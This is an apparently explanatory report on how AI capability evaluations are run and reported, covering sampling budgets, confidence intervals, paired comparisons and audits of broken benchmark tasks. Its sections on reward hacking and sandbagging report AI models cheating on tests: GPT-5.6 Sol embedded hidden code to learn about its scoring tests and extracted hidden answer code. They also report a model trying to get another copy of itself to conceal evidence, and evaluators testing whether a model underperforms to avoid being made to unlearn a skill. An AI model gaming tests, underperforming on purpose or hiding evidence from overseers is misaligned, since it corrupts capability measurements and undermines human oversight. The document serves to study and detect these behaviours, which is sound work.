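Evaluators can also spend a budget on more attempts. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a task, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success is about 65%. In general, if *p* is the chance of success in one attempt and *k* is the number of attempts, the chance of at least one success is

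1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A developer could truthfully report 10% or 65% for the same model, depending on the number of attempts, so the score means little without that number. OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. If a model succeeds 10% of the time and each attempt costs $20, a success costs $200 on average. A model that succeeds half the time at $150 per attempt would cost $300 per success. Someone trying to break into a computer might prefer the less reliable model, because it is easy to check whether an attack worked.

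That changes when checking is expensive. If each attempt produced a laboratory plan that cost $5,000 to try out, the average cost of a success would be about $50,000 with the first model and $10,000 with the second. A 65% score from ten attempts would then exaggerate the first model's usefulness, since the user would have ten plans and no cheap way to tell which one worked. An evaluator who reports the best of several attempts should explain how a real user would identify that attempt. McCaslin and colleagues overlook this in their specimen report. Their evaluator generates five answers to each question and keeps the highest-scoring one, which an attacker without the marking guide could not do.

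The formula can also fail because attempts are not independent. Evaluators often have only an average over many items, and three invented tests show that very different results can produce the same average.

| Chance of success in one attempt | Score with one attempt per item | Score with ten attempts per item |
|---|---|---|
| 10% on every item | 10% | 65% |
| 20% on half the items, none on the rest | 10% | 45% |
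| 100% on a tenth of the items, none on the rest | 10% | 10% |

In the third test, more attempts do not lead to more solved items, because the model always solves the same ones. A broken tool or a misunderstanding that affects every attempt has the same effect. Earlier attempts may also help later ones, if the model can see its previous failures or use files left behind. An evaluator should therefore run the repeated attempts instead of calculating their result from the average.

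The length of each attempt matters too. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens, counting an item as solved if any attempt succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with the split budget, presumably because the short attempts ended too soon. A total such as "ten million tokens per problem" therefore doesn't fully describe a budget without the number and length of the attempts.

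Readers also need to know what feedback the model received between answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing the model to submit more answers raised its score by 25 points when it received feedback on whether each one was right, and by nine points when it did not. Such feedback is realistic for programming, where a user can run the code, but much less so for open-ended expert questions.

### Signs of a weak setup

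An outsider can sometimes tell, without rerunning the test, that a score is too low. METR suggested looking at results by task difficulty in its 2024 guidelines on elicitation, which it described as informed guesses. A model should solve nearly all of the easiest tasks and hardly any of the hardest, so frequent failure on easy tasks points to a problem with the setup. Another warning sign is a new model that is worse than its predecessors at basic skills such as following instructions or using tools.

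METR also separated failures that an evaluator could easily fix from those that probably reflect the model's limits, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical idea. Fixable failures reveal little about the model's ability. They occur, for example, when the harness cuts off part of the instructions or the model submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget left. METR wanted evaluators to read every unsuccessful run in the final test and explain what went wrong. A developer could publish the number of failures of each kind without revealing the tasks. The count should include refusals and deliberate underperformance, since they can also lower a score.

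Even a record of why attempts ended would help. In McFadyen and colleagues' runs with feedback, 39% of the unsuccessful attempts on TerminalBench ended because the model ran out of tokens, compared with about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. In nearly all the others, the model had started repeating the same answer. More tokens would probably have let some of the TerminalBench attempts succeed but few of those on SWE-Bench Pro, and the scores at larger budgets are consistent with this.

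METR also asked evaluators to declare that they knew of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Another team can test this declaration later by trying to beat the score. The declaration would have been useful in the reports that Stein-Perlman criticised for weak elicitation, because a much higher score from outsiders would then have contradicted a specific statement by the company.

### When a score is a lower bound

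If performance is still improving when the evaluator stops, the report should call the score a lower bound, as OpenAI and AISI both recommend. Readers can roughly check whether it is still improving if the report gives the score at the full budget and at half of it. McFadyen and colleagues divide the difference by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, to estimate the gain from a tenfold increase in budget, and treat a gain of less than one point as a sign that the score is levelling off. A model that scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million is improving at about 10 points per tenfold increase, so 43% is not its limit.

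In McCaslin and colleagues' example, a score below 60% was strong evidence that a model lacked an expert's skill. A score of 55% that was still rising with the budget would not support that safety claim, because the model might pass 60% with a larger budget. It would show only that the model could reach 55%, and only if the successes were genuine and the model had no help that a real user would lack.

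A score may level off because the harness manages long tasks badly, not because the model has reached its limit, and a better harness could raise it again. The report can say that more tokens did not help in this setup and list the other improvements the evaluator tried. It should also give the cost in money and the date, because AISI expects falling token prices to make large token budgets affordable for more people.

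### Trade secrets and partial disclosure

Developers can report the number of attempts, the token limit, the active safeguards and the dropped items while revealing little about the design of their harness. They may object that the design itself is a trade secret, with some reason, since a harness that adds 10 or 15 points to a score is worth money and publishing its design would help competitors.

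The most useful partial disclosure is probably the comparison Stein-Perlman recommended, in which the developer also runs the model in a strong public harness. Outsiders with access to the model and the items could then repeat the public run. The developer can report this harness in one line, because McCaslin and colleagues accept the name of an open-source harness in place of a description.

OpenAI's Codex is open source, so outsiders can use it to check some of the company's programming scores. When the Center for AI Safety ran the three versions of GPT-5.4 in Codex, all three scored lower than OpenAI had reported, by 0.3 to 3.7 points. These gaps are small compared with the effect of changing the harness.

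A developer can also report how much each improvement added. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, an imaginary model scores 47.3% in the standard setup, 52.6% with a better harness, and 63.7% when it also has a larger budget and is scored on the best of five answers. Readers can see that the setup matters without learning how the harness works. The last step combines two changes, and testing them separately would show how much of the 11-point gain came from each.

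The effort spent on elicitation is weaker evidence. The six researchers and eight weeks reported in the specimen show that the developer took the work seriously, but a team can spend that long on methods that do not help. When only sensitive details could show that the elicitation was thorough, McCaslin and colleagues accept an attestation from an independent party. This would carry more weight if that party had tried to beat the developer's score and the report included the margin by which it succeeded or failed.

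## Reporting scores, uncertainty and invalid successes

When an independent party beats a developer's score by four points, the developer may have set the model up badly, or the other party may have been lucky. Readers can judge which is more likely only if they know how precise the scores are. ISED calls for a confidence interval with almost every evaluation. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%.

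### The interval around one score

The 83% describes 100 particular questions, but readers usually want to know how the model would do on all questions of that kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the items as a random sample from an endless supply of similar ones. Another sample would be slightly easier or harder and give a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. For items with right-or-wrong answers, it is

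standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of items. For 83 of 100, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points. In about 95% of samples, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true rate, so Miller adds and subtracts that amount, which gives 76% to 90%.

ISED's slightly lower range matches the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate that would put a score of 83% within 1.96 standard errors. The standard error depends on the true rate. It is 4.4 points at the interval's lower end, 74.5%, and 3.1 points at its upper end, 89.1%, so 83% is 1.96 standard errors from each end.

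The two methods nearly agree here but differ more towards the ends of the scale. For 99 correct answers out of 100, Miller's formula gives 97% to 101%, and the Wilson interval is about 95% to 99.8%. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes a checklist under which authors should avoid error bars that extend beyond the possible range. They should also state how they calculated the bars and whether these show the standard deviation or the standard error. With 100 items, the standard deviation is ten times the standard error.

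Some uncertainty intervals should be lopsided. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The upper limit is much further from the estimate in minutes, but both limits differ from it by a factor of about 2.2, which makes sense for a method that measures task length on a logarithmic scale.

On a small test, the interval can be too wide to support any conclusion. The invented developer's 37 correct answers out of 60 give a Wilson interval of 49% to 73%. If science undergraduates score 60%, the developer cannot tell whether its model does better or worse than they do.

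### What the interval leaves out

An interval from a single run includes the randomness in the model's answers but does not show how large that randomness is. On a 100-item test, one model might solve the same 83 items every time, while another might have an 83% chance of solving each item and mostly score between 76% and 90%. If both scored 83% on a single run, they would have the same interval. To distinguish them, an evaluator has to repeat the test and report how much the score changed. Even then, a fault that affects every run, such as a setting that never reaches the model, will not widen the interval.

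Collecting several answers per item makes the score more precise, but the gain is limited. Miller considers a test whose items range evenly from those the model always fails to those it always solves. With 100 such items, his formula gives a standard error of 5 points for one answer per item and 3.2 points for ten. More answers can never reduce the error below 2.9 points, because the items are still only a sample. An evaluator who treated the ten answers to each item as 1,000 separate items would report 1.6 points and greatly overstate the precision.

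Miller advises evaluators not to reduce variation in scores by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. In one of his examples, a model that averages 67% on true-or-false questions at the normal temperature would score 75% with the randomness removed.

The formula also assumes the items are independent. If five questions concern the same laboratory protocol, a model that misunderstands the protocol may get all five wrong. Miller's correction adjusts the standard error for the model's tendency to do unusually well or badly on items from the same source. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correction tripled the standard error for an Anthropic model, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. If the 100 items in ISED's example came from 20 protocols with five questions each, the standard error could be as high as 8.4 points instead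 of 3.8. Miller therefore suggests reporting the number of sources next to the number of items.

No such correction can fix an unrepresentative test. If all 100 items covered techniques that most attackers would not use, another 900 items like them would narrow the interval without making the score more relevant. Similarly, in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data, accounting for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals for time horizons by only 14%. Even the wider intervals do not cover the much larger error that would result if METR's human testers were all unusually fast or slow.

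### Comparing two scores

ISED also considers a second model, which scores 87% on the same 100 questions. It warns that because the two models' intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think the second is better. The caution is justified here, but checking whether intervals overlap is not a test of the difference between the scores.

If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.76² + 3.36²), or about 5 points. The 95% interval for the four-point difference would run from about −6 to +14 points, which includes zero, so the models could be equally good.

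Two 95% confidence intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by more than 1.96 times the sum of their standard errors. If the scores are independent, the difference is significant at the 5% level once it exceeds 1.96 times the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, which is a smaller amount. Suppose two models score 80% and 84% on separate sets of 1,000 items. Their intervals, 77.5% to 82.5% and 81.7% to 86.3%, overlap. But the interval for the difference runs from 0.6 to 7.4 points, so there is good evidence that the second model is better.

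When both models take the same items, the evaluator can estimate the difference between their scores even more precisely. Items that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other, so an unlucky selection of hard items lowers both scores and barely changes the difference. Miller therefore subtracts one model's score from the other's on each item and calculates the standard error of the mean difference.

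Suppose the 87% model alone solves five items, the 83% model alone solves one, and they get the same result on the other 94. The paired standard error is about 2.4 points, half the earlier figure, and the interval runs from −0.8 to +8.8 points. Even this interval slightly overstates the evidence, because the models differ on only six items. If the models were equally good, those six items would split at least as unevenly as five to one 22% of the time, just as six coin tosses would.

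Many other patterns would produce the same two scores.

| Items only the 87% model solves | Items only the 83% model solves | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2.0 points | 0.1 to 7.9 points |
| 5 | 1 | 2.4 points | −0.8 to 8.8 points |
| 15 | 11 | 5.1 points | −6.0 to 14.0 points |

An outsider who has only the totals cannot tell which row applies, and so needs the result on each item to make a paired comparison. A developer that wants to keep those results private can publish the paired standard error for the models it compared, or the correlation between their item scores, which is about 0.78 in the middle row. Miller recommends reporting both. An outsider would still need the item results to add another model to the comparison.

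Miller uses two imaginary models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how easily scores reported without their uncertainty can mislead. Dreadnought wins two of three tests, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and Galleon wins the third by 2.5 points. Only Galleon's win is statistically significant, partly because that test has 5,000 questions, while the one Dreadnought wins by 3.1 points has 164. Most readers who saw only the scores would choose Dreadnought.

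An evaluator can calculate before the run whether a test has enough items to detect a given difference in scores. Miller finds that, on fairly favourable assumptions, a test needs about 970 items to detect a true difference of three points 80% of the time. A test with 198 items, the size of GPQA Diamond, could detect a difference that often only if it were at least about 13 points with one answer per item, or 7.5 points with ten. By the same formula, the invented 60-question test would need a difference of about 24 points with one answer per item. Tests that experts write by hand rarely have 1,000 items, so a developer that finds "no significant improvement" on one should also report how large an improvement the test could have missed.

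### Successes and failures that should not count

These calculations assume that the evaluator has marked every item correctly. OpenAI asks evaluators to review samples from every assessment for problems that distort the score, and to report how confirmed cases affected the score. It lists contamination, reward hacking (earning credit through a shortcut in the task or scorer), refusals, broken items, and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

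Suppose an evaluator checks the 83% result and finds three of these problems.

| Finding | Number of items | Score after correcting for this finding alone |
|---|---|---|
| Success through reward hacking, now counted as failure | 6 | 77% |
| Refusal, now left out | 4 | 86% |
| Broken item that nobody could solve, now left out | 3 | 86% |

With all three corrections, the model has 77 legitimate successes on 93 usable items, which is again 83% because the errors happen to cancel out. Another model with the same refusals and broken items but no reward hacking could also have an original score of 83%, but its corrected score would be 89%. A reader who saw only the original scores would think the models were equally good.

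Refusals are the easiest to handle because readers who know how many there were can work out the lowest and highest possible scores. In this example, counting all four refusals as failures gives 83%, and counting them as successes gives 87%. This range is much less useful when a model refuses most of a test. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's test on dangerous pathogens, so its score would be below 10% if refusals counted as failures and above 90% if they counted as successes. ISED warns that a second model used to count refusals may misclassify some answers in a consistent direction, so the report should also describe how people checked that model's classifications.

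Broken items can raise or lower a score. OpenAI's examples include wrong answer keys and missing files, but also answer files that the model can find. Evaluators naturally look for faults in items that the model failed. If they check only those, their corrections can only raise the score, because they will miss any item that rewarded a wrong answer. The report should therefore state how many of the items that the model passed they also checked. When METR revised its collection in January 2026, it changed or removed tasks mostly because they had confusing descriptions, were easy to reward-hack, or had scoring errors.

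A few broken tasks matter most when evaluators test for very high reliability. If 2% of tasks are impossible, even a perfect model can't complete 99% of them. METR gives this as one reason for not reporting a time horizon at 99% reliability.

### METR's problem with reward hacking

METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs per model. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag possible reward hacking, and then several people review the flagged runs and correct the scores. According to OpenAI, counting only legitimate successes after this review lowered GPT-5.4's estimated time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6.

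A reader who saw only the 13-hour estimate would have concluded that GPT-5.4 was at least as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, for which METR's central estimate was about 12 hours. The corrected estimate for GPT-5.4 is 6 hours, half that of Opus 4.6. At METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days, progress from 6 to 13 hours would take nearly five months. OpenAI reports both estimates, but not how many successes METR rejected or how many tasks were involved, so readers can't tell whether the lower estimate depends on a few long tasks.

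The correction was less successful for GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had run in the same basic harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In some runs, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests METR would use to score it. In another task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

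METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Going by the comparison in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, someone given only the 11.3-hour figure would have thought Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The 71-hour figure would have suggested that Sol was far ahead of both, and the 270-hour figure, about 24 times the lowest, would have suggested an enormous leap. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

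Each treatment depends on a doubtful assumption. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have completed the task honestly, though it may have just found an easier way. Counting it as success assumes that a shortcut demonstrates the skill the task was meant to test. Leaving out the runs assumes that doing so is neutral, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. This is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

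METR's usual method is probably the best of the three for judging whether a model can be trusted with real work, since an employer would not accept a forged result. It is less suitable for setting an upper limit on a dangerous capability. A developer trying to show that a model lacks a skill should assume the model might have been able to solve at least some of the tasks it cheated on, or close the loophole and rerun them.

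METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. Readers should therefore know how independent METR was. ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, and METR disclosed that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says it did not change its conclusions in response to OpenAI's review, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. It accepts no payment for such work, though companies have given it access to models and tokens.

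METR points out that the wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats. The Center for AI Safety has built a separate benchmark of this behaviour, CheatBench. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, the rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers, said that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes help. A report should therefore state what the model was told about shortcuts. CheatBench is designed to detect cheating, so its rates do not show how often the models cheat on other tests. But the differences between models are large enough to affect a ranking if evaluators do not check for cheating.

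The number of confirmed cases also depends on how well the evaluator looks for them. An evaluator could test its detection method on known examples, such as those in MALT, a dataset of real and deliberately prompted reward hacking and sandbagging described in METR's *Featured Research*. If the method caught 80% of the known cases and found six in the evaluation itself, the true number would be nearer seven or eight. A report of "no cases found" is hard to interpret without the method's detection rate.

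### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is harder to detect because a deliberate mistake can look like an honest one. Evaluators can give a model a reason to fail and see whether its score drops. In Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI describes, the reason was that high scores might lead the model's developer to block its deployment or make it unlearn the skill.

GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, scoring 100% on both versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6% on another sandbagging task. Apollo also read the model's reasoning. In 52% of the samples that gave the model a reason to fail, and 0% of the comparison samples, Apollo found at least moderate signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested. The model may have answered honestly because it thought it was being watched, so the scores alone are not enough to rule out that it underperforms to protect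 itself.

The result is still somewhat reassuring. Almost all the answers were correct, so GPT-5.5 must have answered correctly in nearly all of the 48% of samples without those signs. Those samples are better evidence of how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, though a model can suspect one without mentioning it in its reasoning. The comparison with 0% suggests that the threat made the model suspect a test, so a less obvious incentive might be more informative. OpenAI doesn't give the number of samples, which limits what readers can infer from a perfect score. With no failures in 100 independent samples, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, compared with about 0.3% for 1,000 samples.

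In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR considered it a good sign that OpenAI had noticed and reported overt misbehaviour, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR thinks evaluators cannot tell from a traditional pre-release test whether a model has improved or become better at avoiding detection, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

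## Releasing the tasks, transcripts and item-by-item results

METR could report the hidden code in GPT-5.6 Sol's submissions because it had the submissions, and nobody could have found that code from a description of the test and a final score. An evaluator can describe only the faults it knows about, so outsiders need the tasks, the scorer and the model's answers to find the rest.

### What to release

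The table lists the parts of a full release. Item-level data consist of each item, the model's response and the score.

| Part | What an outsider can do with it | Common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Read the tasks and try them | The instructions omit something the scorer requires |
| Environment (the files and software the model works with) | Run the tasks on another model | Files are missing, or the answer is among them |
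| Scorer | Mark old answers again, and check whether wrong answers pass | It differs from the scorer that produced the published results |
| Reference solutions | Check that each task is possible and that the scorer accepts a correct answer | The solution breaks the task's own instructions |
| Harness code and settings | Repeat the run under the same conditions | Settings are missing |
| Item-level data | Recompute the total, and compare models item by item with a paired test | Technical failures look the same as wrong answers |
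| Transcripts | See how the model succeeded or failed | The developer picked them |
| Version log | Separate changes in the test from changes in the model | A new version replaces the tasks instead of repairing them |

In *Every benchmark is broken*, jonathanpgabor audited Terminal-Bench 2, a set of computer tasks, by giving Claude Opus 4.5 the instructions, files, reference solution and tests for each task and asking it to rate the tests from 1 to 5. Claude rated the tests for 15 tasks at 3 or lower. jonathanpgabor read these tasks and judged two to be false alarms, but lacked the expertise to judge another three.

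In the task with the lowest rating, a model has to recover lost changes to a website and merge them into the current version. Copies of the finished files were in a folder the model could open, and the tests checked only the contents of the files, so a model could pass by copying them. In another task, the reference solution accepted internet addresses that the instructions ruled out, and no test covered them. The builders had spent an average of three hours of human review on each task and had set an AI agent to look for ways to cheat. They did not yet have Opus 4.5, however. (At the time of the audit, jonathanpgabor was a fellow at Fulcrum, which makes a tool for this kind of work.)

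A released scorer can also differ from the one described in the paper. The paper on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, praised the thorough tests of the contest website that supplied many of its problems. According to jonathanpgabor, the public release contained different tests, which let some incorrect programs pass. The official leaderboard may have used the better tests, but anyone using the public ones would have got less reliable scores.

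Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe similar faults in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, written after eight months of maintaining inspect_evals, a public collection of more than 70 evaluations that volunteers had adapted to run in the same software. Papers often left out details, and the code published with them had bugs. The volunteers ran strong models on each adapted test and investigated any result that differed from the original by more than 5%. They had to investigate fairly often, because the original researchers had not published settings such as the temperature or the exact service used to reach the model.

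Reruns are also expensive. The volunteers often tested only 10% to 20% of the items, or stopped at $100. With 50 items and a score near 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so a perfect copy of a test would often fall outside a five-point margin by chance. Checking someone else's records costs much less than repeating the run. Abbas and colleagues want a shared database of trusted evaluation logs so that organisations can stop paying to reproduce the same results. They also read logs to confirm that models or people can complete the items and that agents are not failing because of a broken tool.

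### Two public programming benchmarks

In SWE-bench Verified, the model gets the original bug report and the code but not the tests, and it solves a problem only if its change passes all the tests. OpenAI selected the 500 problems in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed independently by three software engineers.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% figure does not apply to all 500 because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed.

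In about 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the bug report. In about 26, the tests checked work that the report did not ask for. One report described a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked fixes for two others.

If no solution could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, so most of the apparent room for improvement would not have existed. But models sometimes pass such problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the problem did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI concluded that the model had information from the release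 notes. A reader who saw only the total score would mistake these 31 successes for programming skill.

OpenAI chose problems that were likely to reveal overly strict tests but unlikely to reveal overly lenient ones. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is better evidence about leniency. METR asked the software's maintainers whether they would accept the models' changes. Their approval rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the automatic score, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers approving only 68% of the original human solutions. The automatic score therefore overstates how much of the models' work a real project would use. Maintainers may reject a working change because it is badly written, so the gap doesn't measure how many solutions failed to work.

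OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. Deng, Da and colleagues (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025) had presented that benchmark in September 2025 as a harder and more realistic test, and had published data and code. The day after OpenAI's recommendation, jonathanpgabor posted *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random tasks done with Claude's help.

The most common problem was that the tests barely checked the feature the model had to build. One task was to let users register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied one. In another task, the software's "is not one of" operator behaved like "is one of", and the tests required this mistake, so a model that followed the instructions correctly would fail. A commenter who checked the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. They had reported this to the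 project and received no reply.

OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of all 731), while software engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share may be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag.

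By then, the Center for AI Safety had added the benchmark to a public dashboard meant to inform discussions of AI safety. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had been quicker to drop it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had found some models copying solutions from the software's recorded history.

### How broken tasks change a score

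If 30% of tasks reject every correct solution, the highest possible score is 70%, and a model that scores 63% has solved 63 of every 70 sound tasks, or 90%. If the broken tasks instead accept any solution, 30 of the model's 63 points come from broken tasks, and it has solved only 33 of every 70 sound tasks, or about 47%.

| What the broken 30% do | Share of sound tasks solved by a model that scores 63% |
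|---|---|
| All reject every solution | 90% |
| Two thirds reject every solution, one third accept any | 76% |
| All accept any solution | 47% |

An outsider who knows only that 30% of a benchmark's tasks are broken cannot correct a model's score, because the model may have passed some of the broken tasks. The best model scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least 75 of the roughly 219 broken ones. Some broken tasks have weak tests that accept wrong solutions, and a model may also guess or remember a requirement that the task doesn't state.

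Broken tasks that affect all models equally narrow the gaps between their scores without changing their order. If 30% of the tasks are broken and reject every solution, models that solve 90% and 80% of the sound tasks score 63% and 56%. The order can change if one model has memorised the broken tasks' hidden requirements. If the weaker model also passed a third of the broken tasks, it would score 66% and appear to be better at programming.

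### A private benchmark with more reported errors

FrontierMath consists of very difficult problems written by professional mathematicians, and Epoch AI has published only 12 of them. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to part of the rest. According to the log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June 2026 update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350.

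Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. The errors could have a larger effect on other conclusions. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, reported known uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. It used that assumption to estimate that 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time. The later audit found errors in four times as many problems as assumed.

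A smaller correction in January 2026 shows why evaluators should keep every answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records faults in two of the 48 private problems in the hardest group. One fault was in the scorer, so Epoch AI could re-score the stored answers, and it found that five of the model versions it had tested had been right. The other was in the problem itself, which made the stored answers useless, so Epoch AI had to rerun every model that had scored above 10%. GPT-5.2 Pro solved both corrected problems, each worth about two points.

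Epoch AI also lists technical failures in the same log. Grok 4 scored 2% on those 48 problems, but errors in connecting to the model affected eight of them, and Epoch AI generally counted such failures as wrong answers. If Grok 4 had solved all eight, it would have scored 19%. That is very unlikely for a model that solved one of the other 40, but readers can judge this only because Epoch AI published the number of failures.

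### Who found the errors, and how long it took

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders could read | All 500 problems | 731 tasks | 12 of 350 problems |
| Date of the version audited | August 2024 | September 2025 | February and July 2025 |
| Who reported the errors | OpenAI in February 2026, after reports by others | jonathanpgabor in February 2026, OpenAI in July | Epoch AI in June 2026 |
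| Share with reported errors | At least 16% | About 30% | 42% |

The shares do not show which benchmark is worst, because the audits used different methods to select problems and different definitions of an error.

SWE-Bench Pro is the best example of why openness helps. Five months after its release, someone with no role in the benchmark found serious faults and could post examples for anyone to check. Finding faults does not fix them, though, and OpenAI kept recommending the benchmark for more than four months after that post. Humanity's Last Exam, a large test of expert knowledge, is another example in favour of publication. More than 1,000 experts had contributed to it, but after its release researchers at FutureHouse, a science organisation, estimated that about 30% of its chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

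SWE-bench Verified gives more mixed evidence. Outsiders had documented faults in it, but the detailed count came 18 months after the release from OpenAI, which had selected the problems. Openness had also damaged the test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of published problems or solutions from memory. The software behind the problems was already public, so keeping the benchmark secret would have reduced this memorization but not eliminated it.

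FrontierMath shows that the owner of a private test can find its errors and admit them. But the owner has to be willing to look, and outsiders cannot check whether the corrected problems are now right. One of the 12 public problems also had an error, which Epoch AI corrected in January. Several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as it was written, but Epoch AI's scorer was set to accept a different one.

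AI models have also made audits much easier. OpenAI observes that evaluation flaws are easier to detect than they were a short time ago, and jonathanpgabor checked all of Terminal-Bench 2 without much effort. Owners of private tests can use the same method, so they have less excuse for leaving errors in. They now need outsiders less for finding errors, but still need them to convince others that the errors are gone.

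### A standard record for each item

Evaluators could release item-level data even when nobody has time to audit every task. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that they do so by default, in a common format, whenever law and ethics allow. To show that this is practical, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items, or about 67 responses per item on average.

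Each record in OpenEval begins with the item, its reference answer, and the name and version of the benchmark. It then lists the responses, each with the model and its settings, the input the model received, and one or more scores. Keeping the original item separate from the input is useful because a harness may have changed the wording or added instructions.

The archive's builders use two statistics to look for poor items. The difficulty index is an item's average score across all models, so a higher value means an easier item. Discrimination is the correlation between models' scores on the item and their total scores on all the other items. On a sound item, models with high totals should outscore models with low totals. The table gives four invented items and five models.

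| Models' score on the other items | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | 0.87 |
| Item B | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | −0.87 |
| Item C | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right | 0 |
| Item D | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Undefined |

Item A works as intended. Item B may have a wrong answer key, which would mark the strongest models' correct answers as wrong. Results on item C are uncorrelated with general performance, perhaps because the question is ambiguous. The correlation for item D is undefined because every model has the same score on it. The item may be impossible, like some SWE-bench Verified problems, or just very hard, and someone has to read it to find out which.

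OpenEval's builders applied these statistics to 567 items from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 1,000 from MMLU-Pro, a version meant to be harder and cleaner. MMLU-Pro had a smaller share of items with low discrimination, which supports its designers' claim to have reduced errors. But many of its items were very easy for the 72 recent models in the sample, and some discriminated poorly even though experts had reviewed them. Leaving out each developer's models in turn barely changed the results. However, the models are not independent, because many share training data, and a shared misconception could make a good item look bad.

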